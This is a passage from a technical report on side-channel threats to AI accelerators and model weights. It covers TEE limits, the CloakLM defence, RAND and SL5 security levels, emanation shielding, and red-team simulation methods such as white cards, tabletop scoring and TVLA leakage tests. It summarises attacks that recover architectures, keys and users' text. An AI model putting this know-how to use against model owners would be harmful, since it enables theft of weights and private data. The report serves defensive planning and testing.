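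This position is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company but worries about intruders. A TEE still protects against another customer who breaks out of their virtual machine, or a criminal who takes over the hypervisor remotely. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the physical security at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. Rezabek (2026) adds that in an ordinary cloud the parties are either the same company or bound by legally enforceable contracts.

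Other customers use a TEE because they do not trust the operator. Schneier replies to the chip makers that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that TEEs are supposed to cover. Some descriptions of the technology support this view. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, say it keeps out people with physical access. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may have physical access to the server and its memory, and exclude only sophisticated methods such as opening the chip's package. A customer who relies on such descriptions expects more than Intel and AMD promise.

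The conflict is greatest in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, describes the user's position: "We don't know where the hardware is." An inspector who relied on attestations to check a company's AI training would have a similar problem, because the company would own the machines.

Customers can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from machines they know to be in a secure place. Intel suggests that operators identify the certificates they hold to show which machines are theirs. Google already signs keys for the security modules of its virtual machines, and Microsoft issues its own confirmation that an attestation is valid, according to Rezabek. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. These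 measures keep out strangers with a forged attestation, but customers then have to trust whoever guards the building, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It is also unclear whether a government could force a cloud company to attack its own customers' TEEs.

### CloakLM

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a defence for a company that trusts the software on its rented server but not the surrounding hardware. It responds to two earlier attacks. Hermes reconstructs a model from the traffic on the PCIe link, which connects the CPU to the GPU. TunnelS copies the GPU's memory while this link is idle. Both attacks are easier because AI software stores weights in long, unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, so an attacker who has only the raw bytes can work out where each layer begins.

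Confidential computing encrypts the link but does not necessarily encrypt the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips only control who may read this memory and leave its contents unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that the H100's memory is unencrypted, but says that Blackwell's B100 adds memory encryption. The protection also requires supported hardware, so a model spread over many machines is not fully protected if even one of them lacks support.

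CloakLM makes stolen bytes harder to reassemble. It sends dummy traffic over the PCIe link to slow down copying, loads the layers in random order, and scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in two-megabyte pages. The GPU can still locate the weights using a table that translates the software's addresses into physical locations. In two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the share of neighbouring addresses that were also neighbours in physical memory fell from more than 90% to less than 3%.

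To test this, Jain and colleagues copied the GPU's memory and tried to put the pages in order. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct answer from the model to check each attempt against. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

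The numbers on each page are still readable, so a smarter attacker would not try every order. If the victim had fine-tuned an open model, the attacker could compare each page with the public weights and probably put most of the pages in order. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who can read the address table, but if the table is in the GPU's memory, a complete copy of that memory would include it. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

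The evidence on Hermes is weaker because the group emulated the attack in software and used only a small image classifier. Loading the layers in random order reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two classes.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of the language models once they were running. Rearranging the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the dummy traffic lengthened loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model and by 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. An operator can rearrange the memory again while the model is in use, but doing so often slows it down. With the dummy traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, which is a modest obstacle for an attacker when a model stays in memory for days or weeks.

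Jain and colleagues argue that many operators avoid confidential computing because it adds 10–20% to response times. Asad and Grunseid measured much less on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, where well-configured language models lost only about 1–3% of their throughput. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a test with about 181 commands per step, confidential computing made the model take 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer when the software combined the commands into one prepared batch. Badly configured systems still lost 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to prefer CloakLM on new hardware, but CloakLM can still add protection where the GPU's memory is unencrypted or some machines don't support confidential computing.

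CloakLM cannot replace a TEE when the operator is the attacker, because it assumes the operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. An operator who controlled them, as in TEE.fail, could look up where the weights are.

Jain and colleagues leave timing attacks out of their defence because they consider them "substantially weaker" than attacks on the link or the memory. They think timing reveals only coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. That ranking is fair for stealing weights, since Hermes copies a small model exactly, while the timing attacks on shared GPUs only identify which model is running. It does not hold for users' text, because Gao and colleagues reconstructed most of it by timing a CPU's cache.

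## What security standards ask for

No organisation can defend itself against every known attack, so planners have to decide which attackers and attacks their defences should stop. This list is called a threat model. Much of the planning for AI companies builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

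RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five levels and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to the third level.

### How the experts rated side channels

For each vector, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The table compares side channels with bribery and social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access).

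| Level | Attacker | Side channels | Social engineering | Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to 20% | 40–60% | up to 20% |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | up to 20% | 60–80% | up to 20% |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | up to 20% | over 80% | 60–80% |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 20–40% | over 80% | 60–80% |
| 5 | Leading state agencies, top-priority operations | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |

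RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak all of a model's weights through a side channel, because the weights are too large and the channel too slow. A cryptographic key is a more realistic target. At one bit per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes, while leaking a terabyte of weights takes about 250,000 years. With the key, an attacker can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights or log in as someone who has access to them. Intelligence agencies have long experience with such attacks. The CIA once studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

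RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of success. For side channels, that is SL4. A company could therefore leave these attacks out of its threat model if it plans only for criminals and its own employees, but not if it expects a foreign intelligence agency to target it.

The estimates are rough, and side channels were among the vectors on which the experts disagreed most. Each estimate also covers only one operation. If three independent operations each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%.

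The same estimate also covers very different attacks, from using antennas to exploiting shared caches. Some insiders have the access that TEE.fail requires, so "up to 20%" may now be too low for them. But the estimate also reflects whether an attacker would choose this method, and an insider with that much access often has easier options.

RAND looked only at the theft of weights, so planners who worry about users' text need a separate assessment. Gao and colleagues' cache attack, for instance, reveals conversations but doesn't help an attacker steal the weights.

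### From device sweeps to shielding

RAND's measures for SL3 include guarded or locked data centres, software that makes weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. None is aimed at emanations, although a sweep might find a hidden antenna or a probe on a server's memory.

Protection against unintended emissions begins at SL4, where the storage system for the weights must withstand eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". TEMPEST is the US government's term for spying through such emissions and for protecting against it. SL4 also bans devices near the system and requires confidential computing where it is available. SL5 adds noise, time delays and a constant inference time. Constant inference time hides early exits from remote attackers, but not necessarily from a program on the same processor core.

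RAND has since extended this framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and includes facilities with emanation shielding among the measures for the top two levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* still lists side channels among the threats to weights.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for SL5 facilities that operators could build with proven technology. These facilities would run finished models, with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use.

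### What 100 decibels means

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed requirements on emanations in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Their standard is a voluntary first draft, meant to defend against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

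The draft puts every system that can reach the weights into a weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. The enclave's rooms follow the construction rules for US intelligence facilities. Radio shielding surrounds them, power conditioning prevents anyone from measuring the load through the power line, and no wireless devices may enter. Openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not create gaps in the enclosure.

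Inside these rooms, the systems that process the weights also need shielded racks. These have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at all frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, as a specification from the National Security Agency (NSA) requires, or offer equivalent protection. The attenuation in decibels is

A = 10 · log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

where P₁ is the power that would reach a receiver without the shield and P₂ is the power that reaches it with the shield. For A = 100, the ratio is 10¹⁰, or ten billion to one. One milliwatt of radio emissions becomes a tenth of a trillionth of a watt.

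In the far field, power falls with the square of the distance, so a ten-billion-fold reduction is equivalent to moving 100,000 times as far away. One metre from a rack with this shielding, the signal is as weak as it would be 100 kilometres from an unshielded one, while ModelSpy's range was about six metres.

An attacker can make up for some of this loss by averaging many recordings of the same model. Averaging n recordings improves the ratio of signal power to noise power n-fold. At 100 kilometres, the signal is about 280 million times weaker than at six metres. ModelSpy needs 0.12 seconds of recording, so an attacker one metre from the rack would have to record for about a year to make up the difference. If the rack achieved only 60 decibels, the same calculation gives less than an hour. Both figures are underestimates, because they assume that the attacker can line up recordings in which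 the signal is far below the noise, and they ignore the shielding around the room.

The required attenuation therefore makes a large practical difference, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether to require the full NSA specification or a reduced one. They also leave open which TEMPEST category should apply to the rooms, and they do not give a price for the racks.

Shielding also has no effect on attacks from inside the rack, such as a probe on the memory or a program that reads the chip's sensors. To counter these, the draft requires two authorised people to be present in the protected rooms at all times and allows the enclave to run only software that the company has tested and signed. The software rule would exclude the spy programs used in the cache and time-slicing attacks, unless an attacker got one approved.

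### Asking before the chip is final

The draft also requires several security features in the AI accelerators themselves:

- a built-in identity and protected storage for keys
- memory that the chip can close to the rest of the server
- encrypted links between chips
- checks that only signed code runs
- attestation that does not rely on the server
- protection against physical tampering

These features would make the accelerator less dependent on the CPU, the weak point in TEE.fail. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that, unlike Nvidia's Blackwell chips, leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system. Commercial chips are unlikely to meet all the requirements on their own while vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

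None of the listed features directly reduces what a chip emits. The draft does not require masking, for example, and relies on shielding in the racks and walls to contain emissions. That is understandable given the overhead of masking, but it leaves the chip's emissions exposed to an attacker who gets a sensor inside the shielding.

Buyers have to request these features before tapeout, when a chip's design goes to the factory, because circuits can't be added to the chip afterward. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach manufacturers that are still planning a chip's basic structure, write the features into the purchase contract and test samples before accepting delivery. Even so, they are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

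The task force's draft covers only measures with long lead times. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding they need it. Six months may be enough to change access rules or install software, but not to design a chip or construct a shielded building. A company that waits until someone has stolen a frontier model through a side channel would need years to respond.

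*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, similarly argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Operators plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centres. Drawing on interviews and other input from 21 experts, IAPS counts side channels among the neglected threats and considers today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against them. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, which makes this assessment hard to check and hinders independent researchers.

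### What ordinary standards leave out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) mention side channels three times. They warn that customers who share hardware could use side channels to spy on each other, that such attacks could compromise AI work in virtual environments, and that credentials could leak from the small processors administrators use to manage servers remotely. They do not link any of these warnings to a specific countermeasure or discuss emanations or shielding.

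This is partly because the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to separate work. Someone planning a new data centre would have to look elsewhere for rules on shielded rooms.

Some of the omissions concern the computing environment itself. Guo and Tomlinson note that the management processors record temperature and power draw, but they do not mention that these readings can identify a model, as Energon showed. They also write that confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's operator. TEE.fail had disproved this nine months earlier for an operator with physical access to the memory. They recommend extensive logging and monitoring, but a passive recording creates no events that a log could capture.

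The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified environments. It compares widely used standards, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models.

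NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control for emissions, which tells organisations to follow national policies according to the category or classification of their information. A private company's weights are usually not classified, so its planners may see no reason to apply the control. Thiergart and colleagues address this by treating weights much as the government treats classified information. They wrote their draft as a supplement to the NIST catalogue, an approach the Foundation for American Innovation also recommends.

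One weakness of the SL5 draft's substitute for government rules is that a company's security chief or site manager would certify the building, whereas a government agency inspects and approves an intelligence facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a company's own certificate means much.

### Passwords first or buildings first

There is a strong argument for spending on other defences first. The experts estimate that a criminal group has a better than 80% chance of getting closer to a company's weights by tricking its staff, and at most a 20% chance through a side channel. Bribery and social engineering would be more reliable than side channels even for a top-priority state operation. An attacker who can obtain an employee's access has little reason to spend months recording emissions, especially since the number of traces needed to recover weights grows quickly with a network's depth.

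RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human threats as highly feasible at every level of attacker. Shielding does not stop an employee from selling a password or discussing a secret technique outside work. RAND therefore advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, which puts staff vetting, access controls and monitoring ahead of measures against emanations.

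It is also uncertain how much the expensive measures would achieve. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, a shielded building is a poor investment.

As an exception to its usual advice, RAND recommends that companies that need to climb several security levels within a few years start slow measures early, in parallel with the basic ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise companies that may eventually need the top levels to identify and plan for slow items such as buildings and staff vetting now, even if full implementation is years away.

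The planners also argue that the lack of a known attack on a frontier model is weak evidence of safety. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public. In RAND's example from cryptography, academics discovered a powerful method for breaking ciphers in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it. An agency that has developed such a method can also reuse it at little extra cost, so the expense of a first laboratory demonstration is a poor guide to the cost of later attacks.

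Secrecy is a reason for caution, but it does not show that anyone is using side channels against AI companies. These documents are also not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate assessments would be. The SL5 Task Force took its security levels from RAND, and at least three of the experts it thanks also advised RAND. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS report and later led RAND's work on algorithmic insights.

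Planners can resolve much of the conflict by separating early decisions from full construction. Requesting a feature from a chip manufacturer or including a shielded room in the plans costs far less than buying every rack, and it keeps the option open. A company whose employees can still copy the weights to a laptop should spend most of its money on preventing that. If it is also designing a data centre for models that a foreign state may want to steal, it has to decide about shielding before construction begins, even if its basic security is still weak.

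## Three ways to simulate a side-channel attack in a test

Red teams seldom run a real side-channel attack, even for a company that is deciding about shielding and wants to know whether its machines are exposed. Instead, the test's organisers can give the team the information a successful attack would have obtained, experts can discuss the attack in a tabletop exercise, or engineers can measure how much the hardware leaks without recovering any secret.

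### Why red teams seldom run the real attack

Few people know how to carry out these attacks on an AI accelerator. Horvath and colleagues had to study in detail how a GPU organises its work before they could recover weights with Kraken, and they count this study among the paper's contributions. Most red teams specialise in breaking into networks and deceiving employees.

The attacks also take a long time. BarraCUDA recorded traces from one small board for ten days. ModelSpy needs only a fraction of a second at the target, but it first required 128,000 training trials on the researchers' own graphics cards. A red team would spend most of its budget repeating published research. If the attack failed, the company wouldn't know whether its hardware was safe or the team lacked practice.

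Measuring right at the chip requires opening a machine, and a slip can destroy an expensive accelerator or interrupt a service. For similar reasons, *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015) recommends testing military systems on replicas when testers cannot reliably get access to the real system, when it is too complex for a controlled experiment, or when the risk of side effects is unacceptable, for example on one-of-a-kind equipment.

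The last problem is that a test can capture other people's data. A spy program on a shared server measures whichever customer is running alongside it, and an antenna picks up every machine within range. The company that orders the test can authorise an attack only on its own data.

### White cards and assumed breach

The simplest way to simulate a side-channel attack is to give the red team what the attack would have produced. This is called a white card, a term that SpecterOps, a security company, traces to the US military, where it means "a simulated event in an operational test". A client may issue a card because a system is too fragile or too important to attack, or because the attack would take too long. The most common card, called an assumed breach, lets the team start inside the client's network, as if it had already broken into a server or tricked an employee out of a password. In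 a side-channel test, the team might start with a model's architecture, a decryption key or a transcript of users' questions.

SpecterOps insists that testers document every card. Its project software, Ghostwriter, has fields for the date and time of issue, a title and a description, and testers can copy the entries into their final report. Without this record, a reader might think the team had stolen a key that the client handed over. Hwang and Bush recommend that whoever coordinates an exercise keep a time-stamped log of all decisions, because analysts otherwise cannot separate valid from invalid data.

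European banks use a similar technique, called a leg-up, in red-team tests under TIBER-EU, a framework for the financial sector. EU law requires financial entities to undergo such tests at least every three years, and in November 2025 the European Central Bank adopted TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The active part of a test lasts at least 12 weeks.

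The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) defines a leg-up as help or information that lets the testers continue when they cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable option. They may have run out of time, or the bank may have defended itself well. The bank's control team, which runs the test from inside, and the supervisor's test manager must both approve the leg-up. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers list possible leg-ups in advance and record what each consists of, who will grant it, the deadline and the procedure.

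Testers normally get a leg-up after they have tried an attack and got stuck, which is also evidence that a defence worked. A side-channel card usually replaces the attempt, so the test produces no such evidence. Besides scenarios based on known attackers, TIBER-EU says testers may add a "Scenario X" with techniques that nobody has yet seen in practice but that they expect in the future. A side-channel attack on an AI accelerator would fit there.

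### What to write on a side-channel card

The organisers should add five entries to the card's title and description, because the result of a side-channel attack is usually incomplete and depends on the conditions. A title and description are enough for a stolen password, which either works or doesn't.

- Access: where the attacker was and what they had to know beforehand. This gives the defenders something they could have noticed.
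- Time: how long the recording took, and how long the preparation took.
- Secret gained: exactly what the attacker learned, and what they did not learn.
- Error rate: how much of the result is wrong.
- Evidence: whether the capability is demonstrated, extrapolated or assumed.

A capability counts as demonstrated if researchers have achieved it on the same kind of target under similar conditions. It is extrapolated if the organisers can explain, step by step, how published results extend to their case. Otherwise it is assumed, and the organisers include it only to see what would happen.

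As an example, take a company that runs an image classifier in PyTorch on an office workstation with a single RTX 3060 Ti. The organisers could fill in a card from the results that Xiao and colleagues published for ModelSpy:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issued | Day 3 of the engagement, 10:00 |
| Title | Classifier's architecture recovered by radio |
| Access | Next room, behind a concrete wall, with a receiver hidden in a backpack; attacker knows the type of graphics card and the software library |
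| Time | 0.12 seconds of recording on average; three months of preparation (assumed) |
| Secret gained | Type, order and settings of the layers; no weights, training data or users' images |
| Error rate | About 4% of the recording assigned to the wrong type of layer; about 14% of settings wrong |
| Evidence | Demonstrated on this graphics card and through this type of wall |

The preparation time is marked as assumed because Xiao and colleagues do not report how long their own preparation took.

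To match the attack's error rate, the organisers should change about one setting in seven before giving the architecture to the red team, and not tell the team which ones. In a network with 50 settings, that is about seven changes. Handing over the true architecture would make the attack look better than it is. Short layers are the best place for the changes, since ModelSpy makes many of its mistakes there.

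The card's evidence entry would depend on the target. For a workstation with a newer generation of GPU, the organisers would have to combine ModelSpy's results through walls with its much weaker results on unfamiliar hardware. Xiao and colleagues did not test that combination, so the entry would be "extrapolated". For a server that divides a language model among eight GPUs, the entry would be "assumed", because nobody has shown that an antenna can separate their signals. The entry would also be "assumed" on a card that granted all the weights of a large language model, and simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that this is a poor assumption.

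### What a granted result can test

The main objection to white cards is that they cannot show whether the hardware leaks, because the organisers decide the result before the test begins. If the company's managers later buy shielded racks because "the red team got our architecture by radio", they are relying on their own assumption.

This objection is correct, and it limits what the company should conclude, but a card still lets the team test everything that happens after the theft. If the card grants a key that decrypts a model's weights, the team can find out whether it can reach the encrypted file, whether anyone notices the key in use, and how quickly the company can replace the key. If the card grants the model's architecture, which is harder to replace, the company may learn that it has no useful response.

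The team can also measure how much damage leaking the architecture would do. It can train a substitute model with the architecture from the card above, create adversarial examples on it and try them on the real classifier. It should then repeat the test with a substitute that has a common public architecture. If both sets of examples succeed about equally often, as they did in one of the ModelSpy experiments, hiding the architecture protects the company less than it thought.

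This method only partly tests detection. The company cannot see a passive recording in its logs, but it can notice the attacker getting into position. The organisers can test this by withholding the card until the team has done so. For example, the team might have to carry a backpack with a harmless box into the next room and stay there for ten minutes. If a guard stops them, they don't get the card. According to the ECB, some national versions of TIBER-EU already allow testers to enter a building and plant a device.

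### Talking the attack through

A table-top exercise does not touch the company's systems. The US Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes a method with four steps and three teams, which the department uses for weapons and other military systems.

The first step, preparation, takes 30 to 60 days. A control team organises the exercise and decides which systems it covers. An operational team brings together people who use, maintain and defend those systems, and describes a mission for them to complete. For an AI company, the mission could be answering hospitals' questions with a language model for 24 hours. An opposing force, usually of four to eight people, plans attacks on the mission. The department suggests including penetration testers, cryptographers and electronic warfare specialists. The last two groups are especially useful for side channels.

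The teams also agree on how to score the attacks, rating impact from 1 to 5. In the department's example, a delay of less than five minutes scores 1 and a delay of more than two and a half hours scores 5. Data loss has its own scale, from no loss to the loss of classified information. An AI company could replace these categories with its own, such as public documentation, architecture, weights and patients' questions. The department warns that a team that settles the scale too late may adjust the scores to fit what it already believes.

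Likelihood is also scored from 1 to 5 and combines an attack's cost with its chance of success. It doesn't account for whether anyone intends to attack, so a 5 means that the attack would be cheap and would probably work, not that the company should expect it.

The second step is the exercise itself, which takes three to five days. The opposing force presents one attack at a time and explains its goal, its assumptions and when in the mission it would happen. The operational team describes what the attack would do to the mission and how staff could work around it. The department wants both sides to cooperate, and encourages the operational team to point out opportunities the attackers missed. The attacks have to be plausible given the system's documentation, but nobody has to prove that they work.

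Analysis takes another 30 to 60 days and usually includes three meetings of up to three days each. The participants give every attack its own row in a table, check its scores and plot it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. They then choose one of four recommendations: test the system, accept the risk, mitigate it or analyse it further. In the last step, the control team presents the results to the technical staff and the leadership. The first three steps take two to four months in total, although a small system may need only a one-day exercise.

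In this invented example, a company offers hospitals an openly available language model on rented servers:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-tenant identifies the model by measuring time slices | 4 | 1 | Accept, because the model is public |
| A customer guesses another customer's prompt from fast replies | 4 | 5 | Mitigate with a separate cache for each customer |
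| A program on the same processor reads questions from the CPU cache | 3 | 5 | Test whether the embedding table is in GPU memory |
| A technician at the cloud company reads memory traffic and steals a key | 2 | 5 | Analyse further who can open the servers |

The grid keeps likelihood and impact separate because multiplying them would give an unlikely but disastrous attack (1 × 5) the same score as an easy but harmless one (5 × 1).

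The scores depend on the experts' judgement, and the Department of War calls testing the most effective way to resolve uncertainty about the findings. A table-top exercise can therefore help a company decide what to measure. In the example, the third attack depends on where the software keeps one table, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. Measuring the radio emissions of every server would cost far more, and would not be worth the effort to protect the architecture of a model that is already public.

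### Fixed inputs against random ones

Leakage assessment is the only one of the three substitutes that shows whether a particular chip leaks. The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) used for its Edge TPU defence. TVLA compares traces recorded with one fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs. Engineers should switch between fixed and random inputs in a random order. Otherwise the chip might warm up between the two sets, and they could mistake the effect of temperature for a leak.

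For each moment in the trace, the engineers compare the two averages using Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

In this formula, m₁ is the average signal for the fixed input, s₁ is its standard deviation and n₁ is the number of traces. The values m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same measures for the random inputs. The top of the fraction is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is the typical size of a difference that noise alone would produce. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

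Suppose the average signal at one moment is 100.3 units for the fixed input and 100.0 for random inputs, with a standard deviation of 5 in both sets. With 10,000 traces in each set, the denominator is √(25/10,000 + 25/10,000), or about 0.071, so t is 0.3 / 0.071 = 4.2 and the chip passes. With 20,000 traces each, the denominator falls to 0.05 and t rises to 6.0, so the same chip fails.

Engineers can adapt this test to a neural network by choosing which inputs to vary. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) tested whether the first weight of a small network was exposed. They varied only the input that the chip multiplies by that weight.

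Testers can look for side-channel leaks without an antenna or a probe. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes using t-scores to look for leaks in encryption that arise when a processor throttles its clock. An AI company could test reply times or a GPU's own power readings in the same way, without opening a machine. Using a separate test server would also avoid recording other customers' data.

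### Why neither a pass nor a fail settles the matter

With a threshold of 4.5, noise alone has about a 6.8 in a million chance of causing a false alarm at a given moment. But a trace may contain 100,000 moments. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − e^(−0.68), or about 49%. *Rosita++* (2021) therefore calls the threshold inadequate for long traces.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the total risk at 1% over 100,000 moments, each test can have only a one in ten million risk, which raises the threshold to about 5.3. Another remedy is to record everything twice and count a leak only if it appears at the same moment in both recordings, as in *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020). With the ordinary threshold, the chance that noise meets this condition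 anywhere in the trace is about five in a million.

A pass is harder to interpret because the threshold limits how often a chip without leaks will fail, but not how often a leaking chip will pass. *POLARIS* (2025) is therefore wrong to treat a chip as protected with 99.999% confidence if t stays within the threshold. In the calculation above, the chip leaked just as much when it passed as when it failed. A pass applies only to the inputs and number of traces tested, so the company should use at least as many traces as a determined attacker could collect.

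The t-test can also miss a leak because it compares only averages. Suppose the signal is always 10 for the fixed input, but for random inputs it is 5 half the time and 15 the other half. The two signals are easy to tell apart, but both average 10, so t stays near zero however many traces the engineers record. Defences that randomise the computation can create leaks of this kind.

Mikulec and colleagues instead used the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of the measurements. They tried both tests on a small network that performed its multiplications in a random order, and the Anderson–Darling test found leaks that the t-test missed. They then ran correlation power analysis at two of the moments the Anderson–Darling test had identified, and recovered the exponent of a weight despite the shuffling. They did not recover the whole model, but the result shows that the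 additional leaks were real and that an attacker could use them.

A fail does not mean that an attacker can recover a secret. *Rosita* (2019) describes the method as a useful first diagnostic that reveals little about whether an attacker can exploit the leak. For example, a chip has to load its input before it computes anything, and this step alone may push t far above 4.5. This is serious if the input is a patient's X-ray, but it does not show that the weights are exposed.

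These limits affect what test organisers may write on a white card. If an accelerator fails a leakage assessment, they have evidence that its signal contains information about the data. They still need a published attack or a calculation to show that an attacker could use the signal to steal an architecture or key. A failed assessment can therefore support an extrapolated capability but not a demonstrated one.

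The t-test can still find weaknesses in chips that already have countermeasures. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) examined encryption on a microcontroller whose designers had added several defences against side channels. The t-test found leaks immediately, and a neural network trained to tell the two sets of traces apart found them too. The researchers considered leaks in the averages unacceptable in such a sophisticated design.

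The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for testing cryptographic modules against side channels, builds on TVLA, according to *Rosita++*. Engineers can use TVLA to compare a fixed input with random ones or to compare two fixed inputs. Because the standard is meant for cryptography, it can guide a company testing the key storage in its servers. For a neural network, the company would have to decide for itself which inputs to compare, how many traces to record and what result to accept.

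### Testing a chip before it exists

Chip designers can run a similar test before manufacturing, when they can still change the circuits. They already simulate a new design to check that it computes correctly. From the same simulation, they can count how many bits change in each clock cycle to estimate the signal.

*SPARC* (2026) applies this idea to processors that handle a secret key. The program simulates many pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair process the same data with different keys, so any systematic difference between them must come from the key. The program calculates t for every clock cycle and marks the cycles in which t exceeds 4.5. It then traces each leak to the signals and instructions that caused it, so a designer learns which part of the circuit to change, whereas a measurement on a finished chip shows only when the leak occurs. Mikulec and colleagues describe another tool,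 SCAR, which uses a neural network to find the leaking modules in a design.

*SPARC* deals with keys, but the designer of an AI accelerator could compare two sets of weights in the same way. This would show whether the design makes the signal depend on the weights, and in which clock cycles. The simulation would not include the noise of a real server, emissions from the circuit board around the chip, or the effects of walls and distance, so it could not predict whether an antenna in the next room would pick up the leak.

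Designers should therefore repeat the test on the finished chip. The survey of power side-channel attacks reports one case where researchers confirmed a simulated assessment by running a fixed-versus-random test on the manufactured chip. They also simulated how often an attacker would have to sample the signal to see the leak.

Companies that buy accelerators mostly cannot run this kind of simulation, because manufacturers keep their designs secret. A buyer can ask for the results before tapeout, along with the other security features in its contract. It can also simulate an attack on its own model without knowing the chip in detail, as Qaiss and colleagues did. The number of traces needed in that simulation applies only to the leakage model and attack method simulated, so a better attack could succeed with fewer.

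### Who has published such tests

Researchers carried out the published leakage assessments of AI hardware and neural networks on their own devices, as in BarraCUDA and the Edge TPU defence. A security company, a central bank and a defence ministry wrote the instructions for white cards, leg-ups and table-top exercises, but none of them wrote for AI hardware.

None of these publications describes a side-channel exercise at an AI laboratory or a government AI institute. Some of these organisations may have run exercises privately, since a laboratory that finds a leak has good reason not to disclose it until it has fixed it. A company planning its first exercise can find procedures in the published work, but no results from a similar organisation to compare with its own.

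## A worked example of a simulated engagement

Brackwater, its customers and all its test results are invented, but the published attacks behind its three white cards are real. The company sells thermal cameras that look for overheating parts in factory switchboards. Each camera contains a Jetson Orin Nano, which runs an image classifier that Brackwater fine-tuned from an open model. The company tests new classifiers on rented GPUs that it shares with the provider's other customers, and it uses its own data centre to train a large language model for maintenance engineers.

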